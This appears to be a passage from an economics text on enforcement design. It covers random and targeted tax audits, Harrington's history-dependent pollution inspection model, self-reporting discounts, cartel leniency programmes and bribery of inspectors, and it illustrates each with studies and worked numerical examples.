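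People with high incomes reacted the other way, and the tax they reported fell sharply compared with the control group. Joel Slemrod said in the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders* that they had not just hired advisers after the letter arrived, because most already used one. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that these taxpayers may treat an audit as a negotiation. If so, a low report might serve as an opening bid. This explanation was proposed after the result was known, but it shows how much depends on assuming that an audit reveals the whole truth.

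A larger experiment in Denmark separated income that only the taxpayer reports from income that an employer or bank also reports to the tax authority. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2008) selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The next year it sent threat-of-audit letters to a random selection from both halves. The later paper, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2010), found almost no evasion of income reported by third parties and substantial evasion of self-reported income. According to Di Gregorio and Paradisi, more than 40% of Danish self-reported income may go undeclared. Past audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

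Third-party reporting largely explains why people evade so little tax when audits are rare. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue that the audit rate is a poor measure of the chance of detection, because computers match returns against third-party reports without any audit. In the US, third parties reported about three-quarters of taxable income in 1992, according to Andreoni and colleagues. But taxpayers declared 91.7% of what they should have, so they also declared much of the income that nobody else had reported, which matching does not explain.

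*Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Uruguay that tested whether the stated audit probability matters. The researchers sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that together paid more than US$200 million a year in taxes. Information about audits reduced evasion, but firms barely responded to the particular probability in the letter. They seem to have reacted to being reminded of audits, without working out the risk. The predictions of inspection models depend on inspectees responding to the difference between, say, 10% and 30%, which these firms mostly did not do.

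### Compliance after an audit

An audit can also change how people report in later years. This effect is hard to measure with ordinary audits, because authorities choose returns that look unusual, and an unusually low income often recovers the next year even without an audit. Random audits avoid this problem because the returns are not chosen for looking unusual.

In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied a UK programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 tax returns. Audits raised reported tax for at least five years, and the extra revenue was about one and a half times what the audits recovered. The effect faded faster for kinds of income that vary more from year to year. They favour the explanation that an audit gives the authority information that limits what the taxpayer can plausibly report later. For example, the authority can use this year's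 figures to predict someone's pension next year much more accurately than their freelance earnings.

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that US audits raise at least three times as much revenue through later compliance as they do at first. With this later revenue included, a dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with about $5 for people with below-median incomes. Audits may also influence people who have not been audited. Alm, Jackson and McKee cite a study of US states from 1977 to 1986 in which each dollar of revenue from audits was associated with another $6 of revenue. Comparisons between states are weaker evidence than random audits, since states with more audits may differ in other ways.

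Some audits reduce later compliance. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, find that face-to-face audits generally increase it strongly, while cheaper audits by post sometimes reduce it. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, offer a possible reason from a laboratory experiment. Audits that detected most of the undeclared income increased later compliance, while audits that missed most of it reduced compliance. A taxpayer whose undeclared income goes undetected in a superficial audit has presumably learned that the authority misses a lot. An authority that counts only the number of audits could therefore lose tax revenue by carrying out more of them.

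### Village roads and municipal budgets

Audits of public spending check officials instead of taxpayers. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment with more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Some villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly check their project, while the others faced the usual 4% chance of an audit. Engineers independently estimated what each road should have cost and compared that with the village's reported spending.

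Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing money by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% of spending. In the basic game, guaranteed inspection would have eliminated violations. One reason it did not is that an audit may fail to produce evidence that leads to punishment, and then the expected penalty stays low however likely the audit is. Officials also seem to have changed how they profited, since audits led projects to hire more of the officials' relatives. Inviting villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average.

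Brazil chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. Using a model, they attribute most of the reduction to mayors' fear of prosecution and other consequences besides losing an election. The lottery made the comparison between municipalities fair and made it hard for a mayor to claim that an audit was politically motivated.

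### Random or targeted selection

Random audits bring in much less money per audit than targeted ones. Andreoni and colleagues report that random IRS audits led to an average of $289 in additional tax, while other audits led to more than $5,500. At these rates, an authority that does 1,000 targeted audits a year would lose about 5% of its audit revenue if it replaced 50 of them with random ones.

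A tax agency that audited some returns at random would learn how much evasion there is and where. If it audited only the returns it already suspected, it could not find out that it was suspecting the wrong people. The IRS built the score it used to select other returns from the results of its random audits. Even random audits miss some evasion, especially on cash income that no third party reports.

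The revenue from an audit is also a poor measure of how much evasion the audit policy deters. Under the cutoff rule, people with low incomes report honestly because of audits that recover nothing. An authority that chose audits only for their revenue would drop them. But spreading audits evenly could leave everyone's chance of an audit below the deterrence threshold, as it did in the example with 15 audits. I think the best case is for targeting most audits and choosing a few at random, enough to test the targeting.

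Targeting can also burden some groups more than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS does not know taxpayers' race. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Selecting the claimants who had underpaid the most tax would not have produced a higher audit rate for Black claimants. The disparity therefore came at least partly from what the IRS chose to look for, and a different target could reduce it without making audits random.

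## Inspecting past violators more often

A tax auditor can use this year's returns to decide whom to audit. A pollution inspector often has no such report but knows what earlier visits found. Under history-dependent enforcement, the inspection probability or the penalty depends on the inspectee's record, so a violation today can lead to closer scrutiny later.

Economists took up the idea partly because plants appeared to comply with US pollution rules most of the time, although compliance cost them far more than they could expect to pay in fines. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) reports that Connecticut authorities recorded about 800 violations in an average year and penalized only 21 of them, with an average fine of $221, which works out to less than $6 per known violation.

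### Two groups of plants

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, offered an explanation. The agency divides plants into two groups. It inspects plants in group 1 with a low probability p₁ and fines violators f₁. In group 2, the inspection probability p₂ and the fine f₂ are both higher. A plant caught violating in group 1 moves to group 2. It can return to group 1 only after an inspection finds it compliant, and then with probability u.

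A violating plant saves g, the cost of compliance, even if an inspector catches it. The fine f therefore equals g + F in the earlier notation, and a plant inspected with the same probability p in every period would comply only if g ≤ pf. In the model, inspectors make no errors, and the law or political pressure caps the fine.

Let E₁ and E₂ be the total cost that a plant in each group expects from now on, and let δ be the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. In group 2, violating costs p₂f₂ on average and leaves the plant where it is. Complying costs g but gives the plant a chance p₂u of returning to group 1, which saves it E₂ − E₁ from the next period on. The plant complies if

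g ≤ p₂f₂ + δp₂u(E₂ − E₁).

At the highest g that satisfies this condition, complying and violating cost the same, so E₂ equals the cost of violating forever in group 2, p₂f₂/(1 − δ). A plant that violates in group 1 has E₁ = p₁f₁ + δ[(1 − p₁)E₁ + p₁E₂]. Substituting these values gives

g ≤ p₂f₂ + δp₂u(p₂f₂ − p₁f₁)/[1 − δ(1 − p₁)].

The first term is the ordinary expected fine. The second is the value of getting out of group 2, and it can make a plant comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine. Economists call this effect leverage.

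In group 1, a plant complies only if its compliance cost g ≤ p₁f₁. The threat of being moved to group 2 adds no deterrence, because at worst the plant would have to comply there, and it would already pay that cost by complying in group 1. Plants with low compliance costs therefore always comply, and plants with very high costs never do. Those in between violate in group 1, where their official status is better, and comply in group 2.

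### What the threat saves

Suppose 1,000 plants each have a compliance cost of 200, the maximum fine is 300 and δ = 0.9. The agency inspects 5% of group 1 each period and does not fine the violators it finds there. It inspects 40% of group 2, fines violators 300, and moves 30% of the plants it finds compliant back to group 1.

The expected fine in group 2 is only 120, but the prospect of release is worth another 89, so plants there comply. On average 294 plants are in group 2, and the agency makes 153 inspections per period. If it spread the same 153 inspections evenly, the expected fine would be 46 and every plant would violate. Nobody in the two-group example pays a fine, which fits the Connecticut record. Plants value release because the agency is lenient in group 1, although an observer might call that leniency lax.

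A fairer comparison is with an agency that announces a fixed group of 294 plants and inspects two-thirds of them each period, which is just enough to deter violations and takes 196 inspections. Using records helps less as the agency aims for more compliance. To keep 800 plants compliant, the best two-group policy needs about 496 inspections, compared with 533 for a fixed group. To make all 1,000 comply, the agency has to inspect every plant at the ordinary deterrence rate of two-thirds.

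*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) presents a cheaper way to run the two groups. The agency never inspects group 1 but moves plants from it into group 2 at random. It returns a plant to group 1 as soon as an inspection finds it compliant. In the example, the agency would move about 12% of group 1 each period and inspect just under 30% of group 2.

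| Policy | Inspections per period | Plants complying |
|---|---|---|
| **Same probability for every plant** | 153 | 0 |
| **Fixed group, announced in advance** | 196 | 294 |
| **Harrington's rules** | 153 | 294 |
| **Friesen's random entry** | 87 | 294 |

Random entry works because a plant's incentive to comply in group 2 depends on how long it can expect to stay out once released, regardless of why it went in. But Friesen's scheme is not feasible if compliance is very expensive relative to the fine or the agency wants most plants to comply. It also leaves violations in group 1 undetected, which would be hard to defend if those violations were dangerous.

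Both schemes are fragile. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's result depends heavily on firms being identical and on the agency knowing their compliance costs. If compliance in the example cost 210 instead of 200, plants in group 2 would violate too. None would ever earn release, so all 1,000 plants would end up in group 2, and the agency would make 400 inspections per period without securing any compliance. Even when the scheme works, identical plants control their pollution by different amounts, which usually makes a given reduction more expensive than necessary.

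The idea came from taxation, where Landsberger and Meilijson (1982) and Greenberg (1984) had already modelled authorities that audit people according to their past record. Greenberg added a third group, for habitual offenders, that no one can leave, which can reduce violations dramatically. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that the third group fails if inspections can produce false alarms, because every honest firm eventually lands in it and the authority has to inspect everybody all the time.

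Leniency can also induce a firm to comply with a different rule, rather than to comply later. In the model in *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999), a firm faces two rules. Each might cost 15 to obey, while the maximum penalty for breaking either is 10. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts because complying costs only 15. The offer backfires if each rule costs the firm less than 10 to obey, because the firm would otherwise have obeyed both.

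### A test with students

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's rules on 114 students at Purdue University. Participants in group 1 faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in group 2 faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The game had a 90% chance of continuing after each period, which gave participants a reason to care about which group they would be in later. The experiment varied the cost of compliance and the chance that a participant found compliant in group 2 would return to group 1.

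By the formula above, participants in group 2 should comply at any cost up to 172.5 if u is 10%, and up to 352.5 if u is 90%. The table shows the predicted and observed violation rates in group 2.

| Compliance cost | u = 10% | u = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0% predicted, 22% observed | 0% predicted, 18% observed |
| **200** | 100% predicted, 49% observed | 0% predicted, 37% observed |
| **375** | 100% predicted, 81% observed | 100% predicted, 64% observed |

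The middle row is the best test of leverage, because compliance costs more than the expected fine of 150. A better chance of release reduced violations there by 12 percentage points, compared with the 100 that the model predicts. In group 1, where the model predicts that everyone will violate at these costs, between 73% and 93% of choices were violations.

Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by the same kind of random error that fits the Leipzig experiments on theft. Risk aversion did not help explain the results. A policy that makes compliance only slightly better than violation, as the cheapest version of Harrington's scheme does, would therefore leave many people violating, so an agency needs a larger margin. Cason and Gangadharan also describe an experiment by Clark and colleagues that compared Harrington's rules with Friesen's. Friesen's rules needed slightly fewer inspections, but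 there was a trade-off between saving inspections and securing compliance.

### Escalation in US air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats plants that repeatedly break air pollution rules much as Harrington's model suggests. They face high fines, and the agency can designate them "high priority violators". In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled how plants decide when to invest in pollution control under this system, and estimated how much investment, fines and the designation cost them.

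They then simulated an EPA that ignored plants' records. Damage from pollution would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and total fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage the same. Escalation limits damage with lower total fines because the threat of a heavy fine for the next violation encourages a plant to invest after the first, and a plant that invests in time avoids that fine.

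These figures depend on the model of how plants would respond without escalation, because nobody has observed the EPA operating without it. The policy also raises both fines and scrutiny, and the totals do not separate the effect of more inspections from that of harsher penalties.

### Random inspections in Gujarat

An inspector can use more than a plant's formal record to decide whether to target it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test how well it chose plants to inspect. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance in that group rose only slightly.

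When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose caused three times as much abatement as the same number of random ones. In a 2014 version of the paper, they explain that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters, whom random inspections were less likely to reach. If the regulator seldom punishes moderate violations, even an unexpected visit that uncovers one does little to deter the next.

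The threefold advantage comes from a model fitted to the experiment, and it compares discretion with purely random assignment, not with a formula based on past violations. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. Its choices were better than random, but more accurate measurements would have improved them.

### Announced audits and actual audits

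*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) analysed a small experiment by Norway's environmental regulator. Announcing that audits would become more frequent had no effect on firms' compliance, but audited firms complied substantially more afterwards. Like the Uruguayan firms that barely reacted to the audit probability in a letter, these firms seem to have responded more to being audited than to being told how likely an audit was. The improvement after an audit fits Harrington's model if firms expected closer scrutiny, but they may also have learned what the rules required.

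Evidence from Norway also casts doubt on the puzzle Harrington set out to explain. Inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined violators, yet serious violations seemed relatively rare. In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) looked at minor and serious violations separately. Enforcement was lax for minor violations, which were common, while serious violations were rarer and carried a more credible threat of punishment. This is roughly what a model would predict if enforcement didn't depend on a firm's past record.

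### Pollution on unmonitored days

Targeting inspections by past record fails if inspectees can look clean whenever they are measured. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air quality monitors take a sample only once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) uses satellite data to examine air quality on the other five days.

Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap arose because polluters cut back briefly on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association, the areas with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

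This is the earlier example of a visit every fifth day, but on a national scale. A factory can reduce its emissions on the sampling day and raise them again the next. Sampling on random days would make this harder, and continuous monitoring would leave no day unmonitored as long as the monitor was running.

### Violations that change form

In Harrington's model, the agency can recognize a second violation as easily as the first. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, drop that assumption. In their model, a firm that the regulator has caught and sanctioned can pay to redesign its harmful conduct, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* gives the example of firms that use algorithms to change the technical form of a scheme while keeping prices as high as before.

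With a limited sanction, the model has three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, violates until the regulator recognizes the violation, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. Suppose, for example, that the violation earns the firm 1 per period, the sanction is 6 when the regulator recognizes it, and a redesign costs 4. If the chance of recognition in each period is r, each version lasts 1/r periods on average.

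A redesigned version must recover its cost of 10, so redesigning is profitable when r is below 10%. Raising r from 3% to 6% doubles the regulator's caseload, but the firm violates all the time in both cases. Between 10% and about 17%, the firm violates until the regulator first recognizes the violation, and then stops. Above 17%, even the first version loses money on average, so the firm complies.

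Partial investment in monitoring can therefore create more work without reducing harm. If the firm also uses AI and its redesign cost falls from 4 to 1, redesigning remains worthwhile for the firm until the regulator reaches about 14%. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model but do not test it on real enforcement data.

Human review can be another bottleneck. Suppose a monitoring system flags 100 cases a week, of which 20 are real violations, and staff can examine only 50. If they pick cases at random, they will find about 10 of the violations. If a more sensitive system flags 300 cases, including 30 real violations, they will find only about 5. Jin and colleagues conclude that the rate of false positives matters as much as the intensity of detection.

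### Clean records and favoured plants

A clean record may mean only that nobody has found a violation. Heyes points out that US agencies usually listed a plant as compliant unless they had shown that it wasn't. A 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the federal government's auditor, estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. If that estimate is roughly right, much of the good behaviour that Harrington's model explains may not have existed, and an agency that relied on the list would have excused violators from inspection.

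Some records may be clean because someone switched off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou compared the times when air monitors were out of action with local pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 US monitors, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing is suspicious but does not prove intent in each case.

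Targeting can also reinforce its own mistakes. If one plant in ten is violating in each of two districts, an agency that makes 80 visits to the first and 20 to the second will record about eight violations in the first and two in the second. If it then allocates next year's visits in proportion to those totals, it will repeat the same split. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) show in *Predictive Enforcement* that enforcement that overlooks this effect can do as badly as enforcement that uses no data.

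An agency that does account for it has a reason to visit places where it expects few violations, because each visit also yields information. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Dynamic Monitoring*, find that this need for data keeps the inspector watchful and lowers the violation rate. In the simultaneous game of the running example, if the information from a visit were worth 0.4 to the inspector, the net cost of inspecting would fall from 1 to 0.6 and the violation rate from 12.5% to 7.5%.

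Discretion also lets an inspector spare a friend, harass a rival or take bribes in exchange for not visiting. Choosing plants at random prevents such favouritism, but in Gujarat replacing the regulator's choices with random ones would have lost about two-thirds of the abatement from those visits. An agency could instead choose a small share of visits at random and send different staff to make them. If plants that an inspector rated as clean kept failing the random visits, the agency would know to check either the ratings or the inspector.

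## Rewarding disclosure alongside random audits

An inspector can encourage self-reporting by offering a lower penalty to inspectees who disclose their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that such an offer can reduce the number of inspections while leaving deterrence almost unchanged.

Suppose the inspector checks one firm in five and fines violators 4. Unlike in the running example, a caught violator keeps the gain, so F is now the whole fine. A violator that stays silent expects to pay pF = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If violators that report themselves pay slightly less than 0.8 and avoid inspection, a violator that cares only about the average result will report. Firms still violate only if they gain more than about 0.8, so nearly the same firms violate as before, but the inspector needs to check only one in five of the firms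 that reported nothing.

The table shows the results for 1,000 firms whose gains from violating are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Policy | Violations | Reports | Inspections | Fines and charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reporting, p = 0.2** | 600 | 0 | 200 | 480 |
| **Charge just under 0.8, p = 0.2** | 600 | 600 | 80 | 480 |
| **Charge of 0.4, p = 0.2** | 800 | 800 | 40 | 320 |
| **Charge of 0.8, p = 0.1** | 800 | 0 | 100 | 320 |

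When the charge is just under 0.8, every violator reports, so all 80 inspections are of compliant firms. The inspector is then as tempted to stop checking as a leader that has secured full compliance, but firms would no longer report if they learned that it had stopped. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of a US programme for environmental violations, likewise concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but cannot eliminate them, because the deterrent must stay credible.

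### Large discounts and weak threats

Cutting the charge to 0.4 increases the number of reports by a third, but only because 200 more firms find it worthwhile to violate. Halving the inspection probability also leads 200 more firms to violate, and it ends reporting altogether because a silent violator then expects to pay only 0.4. To restore reporting, the inspector would have to halve the charge as well, and deterrence would stay at the lower level.

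Real firms differ in how likely they are to be caught, so disclosure would decline more gradually than in the table. Kaplow and Shavell write that some violators may not report because the discount is too small, because they underestimate the risk or do not know they have broken a rule, or because they know they are unlikely to be caught. With p = 0.2, the discount has to be at least 80%, but Kaplow and Shavell observe that actual discounts are often modest even where punishment is far from certain.

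The savings also depend on how the authority finds violations. If the police know about a crime but not who committed it, a confession ends the investigation. The discount should then start large and shrink as the police gather evidence. For speeding, confessions save almost nothing, because the police need just as many patrols to watch the other drivers.

### Repairs, errors and paperwork

Early disclosure is more valuable if somebody can still repair the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that firms that stay silent clean up only if caught, while firms that report always do any clean-up worth its cost. If the 600 violations in the example were leaks, firms would repair 120 of them after inspections, but all 600 if they reported them.

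Innes also finds that the government can raise the penalty for silence at no cost and then inspect less. In the example, a fine of 8 would let the inspector halve p to 0.1 and keep the charge near 0.8. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that threatening prison for concealing a violation can make violators report it, and if they all do, nobody has to serve the sentence.

That argument depends on accurate inspections. Arun Malik independently studied self-reporting with imperfect audits in a 1993 article on pollution, and Kaplow and Shavell show that errors increase the savings from reporting. Suppose the false alarm probability α is 5% and the missed-detection probability β is 20%. A firm then violates if its gain exceeds pF(1 − α − β), which is 0.6 instead of 0.8. To restore the old level of deterrence, the inspector must raise p to about 27%. That takes 267 inspections without reporting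 and 107 with it, so reporting now saves 160 inspections instead of 120. But since all the guilty firms have already reported, the only firms fined after an inspection are about five innocent ones, because of false alarms.

Reporting also creates paperwork. For every five violators, it saves the inspector one inspection but adds four payments to process, because all five violators pay instead of one. If processing a payment costs more than a quarter as much as an inspection, reporting costs more than it saves.

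### Offences with several participants

Many competition authorities offer leniency, which reduces or cancels the fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report itself and the others. Each member then has to worry about being reported by a partner as well as being caught by the authority.

Suppose two firms each expect another 2 in profits if their cartel continues. The authority has a 20% chance of discovering it and would fine each firm 4. The first firm to report pays nothing, and if both report at once, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

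| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays silent** | 1.2 | −4 |
| **Firm reports** | 0 | −2 |

If each firm is sure the other will stay silent, neither reports. A firm does better to report if it thinks its partner is more than 37.5% likely to do so. If the authority's own chance of discovering the cartel rises to 40%, that threshold drops to about 17%. A US submission to the OECD in 2023 likewise describes outside risks of detection as adding to the pressure to defect. An authority that let leniency cases crowd out its own investigations would weaken that pressure.

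Motta and Polo (1999), in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, warn that leniency also lowers the expected cost of misbehaviour by reducing fines. In the published version of their model, Motta and Polo (2003) consider firms that plan to confess whenever an investigation opens and to resume colluding once it closes. For example, suppose an investigation has a 40% chance of opening and succeeds half the time if firms stay silent. With a full fine of 4, a silent firm expects to pay 0.8. If the authority fines firms only 1 when they confess after the investigation opens, the expected fine falls to 0.4, even though the conviction rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

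### Leniency, amnesties and rewards

An amnesty forgives past violations if people disclose them before a deadline, whether or not anyone else has come forward. A whistleblower reward is a payment for information about someone else's violation, usually to a person who took no part in it.

These categories can overlap. Suppose a sales manager who helped to fix prices goes to the authority before her employer does. She has reported her own offence, but the company has not reported its own and may have lost its chance of leniency as a result. Spagnolo writes in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that the US introduced separate leniency policies for companies in 1993 and for individuals in 1994. Angelucci and Han note that company schemes often protect the employees involved, while employee schemes are rare and have no systematic approach to the company's penalty.

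If the authority also pays the manager a share of her employer's fine, she is a paid whistleblower as well as an offender, and she could profit from a cartel she helped start. If the authority instead promises to forgive everyone who comes forward by June, that is an amnesty, and it doesn't matter whether she or her employer reports first.

An unexpected amnesty cannot affect past decisions to violate, but an expected one can encourage new violations. If violators in the first example thought there was an even chance of a free amnesty before any inspection, their expected fine would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and violations would rise from 600 to 800.

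Offshore tax disclosure schemes combine elements of amnesty and self-reporting. The US ran such schemes between 2009 and 2018, while pressing foreign banks for information about their American customers. People who disclosed hidden accounts generally paid back taxes and a penalty in return for protection from prosecution. The money these schemes raise is a poor measure of their success, because it includes tax that the authority might have collected anyway once the banks supplied the names, and it does not show how many accounts remain hidden.

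*How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (de Véricourt, Sun and Wang, 2018) proposes paying firms to disclose their own spills and leaks, with rewards that decline between inspections. This seems better suited to accidents than to deliberate violations, since a firm might break a rule deliberately to collect the reward.

### Cartel discoveries after leniency

Leniency has produced many cartel cases, but a rise in discoveries could mean better detection or more cartels. The pattern over time can help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose there are 100 cartels, the authority discovers 20 a year, and 20 new ones form. If leniency doubles the discovery rate to 40%, discoveries rise to 40 in the first year. If 20 new cartels still form each year, discoveries eventually return to 20. If leniency deters some of them and only 12 form each year, discoveries eventually fall to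 12, below the original 20.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, derived predictions of this kind from a model of cartel behaviour and tested them on all the cartel indictments and similar charges that US authorities issued over 20 years. The results are consistent with the 1993 reform having improved both detection and deterrence. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can count hidden cartels, and other changes in enforcement could affect when cartels are discovered. Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996.

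Competition Policy International (2022) reports that leniency applications fell by 64% between 2015 and 2020, from an average of 12 to 4.4. Of 40 jurisdictions with active programmes and enough data, 29 received fewer applications in 2020 than in 2015, and only six received more. There may be fewer cartels to report, but members may also be less afraid of discovery or expect less benefit from confessing. We cannot tell which from the number of applications alone.

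### Cartels in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers see cartels that nobody reports. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) had pairs of participants act as competing firms and repeatedly choose prices between 0 and 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100, and if both charged 9, each earned 180. But a firm that charged 7 while its partner charged 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. A pair formed a cartel if both participants agreed to discuss prices.

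Each participant played under one of four systems: no enforcement, fines, fines with leniency for the first to report, or fines with a reward for reporting. In all but the first, participants could report the cartel both before and after they saw each other's prices, so a participant could undercut the partner and report the cartel before the partner saw the lower price.

Fines reduced the number of cartels, but the remaining cartels charged so much more that average prices were higher than without enforcement. Participants reported partners who undercut them, even though they also had to pay a fine, and this threat helped hold the cartels together. Leniency reduced the number of cartels further and lowered average prices compared with fines alone, but not compared with no enforcement. After a member undercut and reported its partner, the pair almost never formed another cartel.

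Rewards brought prices down to the competitive level. Some participants still formed cartels, mainly to report their partners and collect the reward. Bigoni and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found no extra deterrence from rewards, but participants in that experiment played the game only once and so had less chance to learn. The behavior of students facing fixed fines is only a rough guide to that of executives, whose fines usually depend on how long the cartel lasted. Still, the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues shows that an authority could reduce the number of cartels and still leave customers paying more.

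### What plants choose to disclose

The EPA reduces penalties for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Under its Audit Policy, it can waive the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was, but only if the firm found the violation independently of any inspection or investigation.

The EPA has cited the programme's record as evidence of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that firms disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor. They were more likely than the others to concern reporting requirements and less likely to concern emissions. Firms may be disclosing small breaches to draw attention away from large ones. Alternatively, internal audits may be better at finding missing paperwork, or the firms that disclose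 may have no large violations to hide. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that many disclosures do not necessarily mean good compliance with the rules that matter most.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms improved their regulatory compliance and environmental performance after they disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. Regulators treated the disclosures as a sign of effective self-policing and shifted enforcement away from these firms. Fewer inspections can also mean fewer recorded violations, so the compliance record is harder to interpret.

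In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short also reported a decline in abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which is harder to attribute to fewer inspections. However, they found strong evidence of improvement only among plants with clean past records, and none among plants with worse records. Plants also chose whether to disclose, so those that did may already have been planning to improve.

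Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests how much less often an inspector can check firms that disclose a minor violation. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 for reporting an emissions violation and 0.4 for reporting a paperwork violation, and a firm can lose at most 4. The inspector has to check 20% of firms that report nothing and (0.8 − 0.4)/(4 − 0.4), or about 11%, of those that report only a paperwork violation. If it stopped checking the second group, a firm with an emissions violation could halve its penalty by reporting a paperwork violation instead.

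## Inspectors who can be bribed or captured

An inspector who finds a violation can report it or take a bribe to stay silent. Suppose a caught violator pays a fine f but keeps the gain g, as in Harrington's model. Then f equals g + F in the notation of the basic game. In the running example, f is 5, so the violator would pay up to 5 to avoid the fine, and an inspector who earns nothing by reporting would accept any amount. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, assume that the two make a deal whenever both can gain from it. If bargaining power gives the inspector a share λ of the avoided fine, the bribe is λf.

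With an even split, the bribe is 2.5. A violator then expects to lose 2.5p instead of 5p, so the deterrence threshold doubles from g/f = 20% to g/(λf) = 40%. Doubling the fine to 10 raises the bribe to 5 and brings the threshold back to 20%, but it also doubles what the inspector earns by staying silent. The authority can't raise the fine if it is already as high as violators can pay.

A corrupt inspector can also threaten to accuse an innocent person. Polinsky and Shavell call this extortion if the victim pays to avoid the accusation, and framing if the inspector makes the accusation. Both weaken deterrence in the same way as false alarms. The last row of the table covers the case where an innocent inspectee is a fifth as likely to face extortion as a violator is to be caught.

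| Deterrence threshold | Fine of 5 | Fine of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest inspector** | 20% | 10% |
| **Bribes, split evenly** | 40% | 20% |
| **Bribes and extortion** | 50% | 25% |

A violator who expects the inspector to take a bribe and then come back for more may refuse to pay. The inspector can ease this worry by handing over the evidence, or may keep the bargain to maintain a reputation for doing so.

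### Wages, rewards and contracts

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes the best-known remedy, which is to pay inspectors more than they could earn elsewhere, monitor them, and dismiss those who take bribes. Suppose one bribe in ten is detected, and the inspector then loses the job but keeps the money. Since the violator would pay up to 5, the inspector refuses every offer only if the job is worth at least 50 more than the next best one, counting all future pay. If only one bribe in a hundred is detected, the job must be worth at least 500 more.

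The effect of high wages on corruption depends on monitoring. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Wages also have less effect on an inspector close to retirement, who has little future pay to lose. A bond that is forfeited for misconduct could give such an inspector more to lose.

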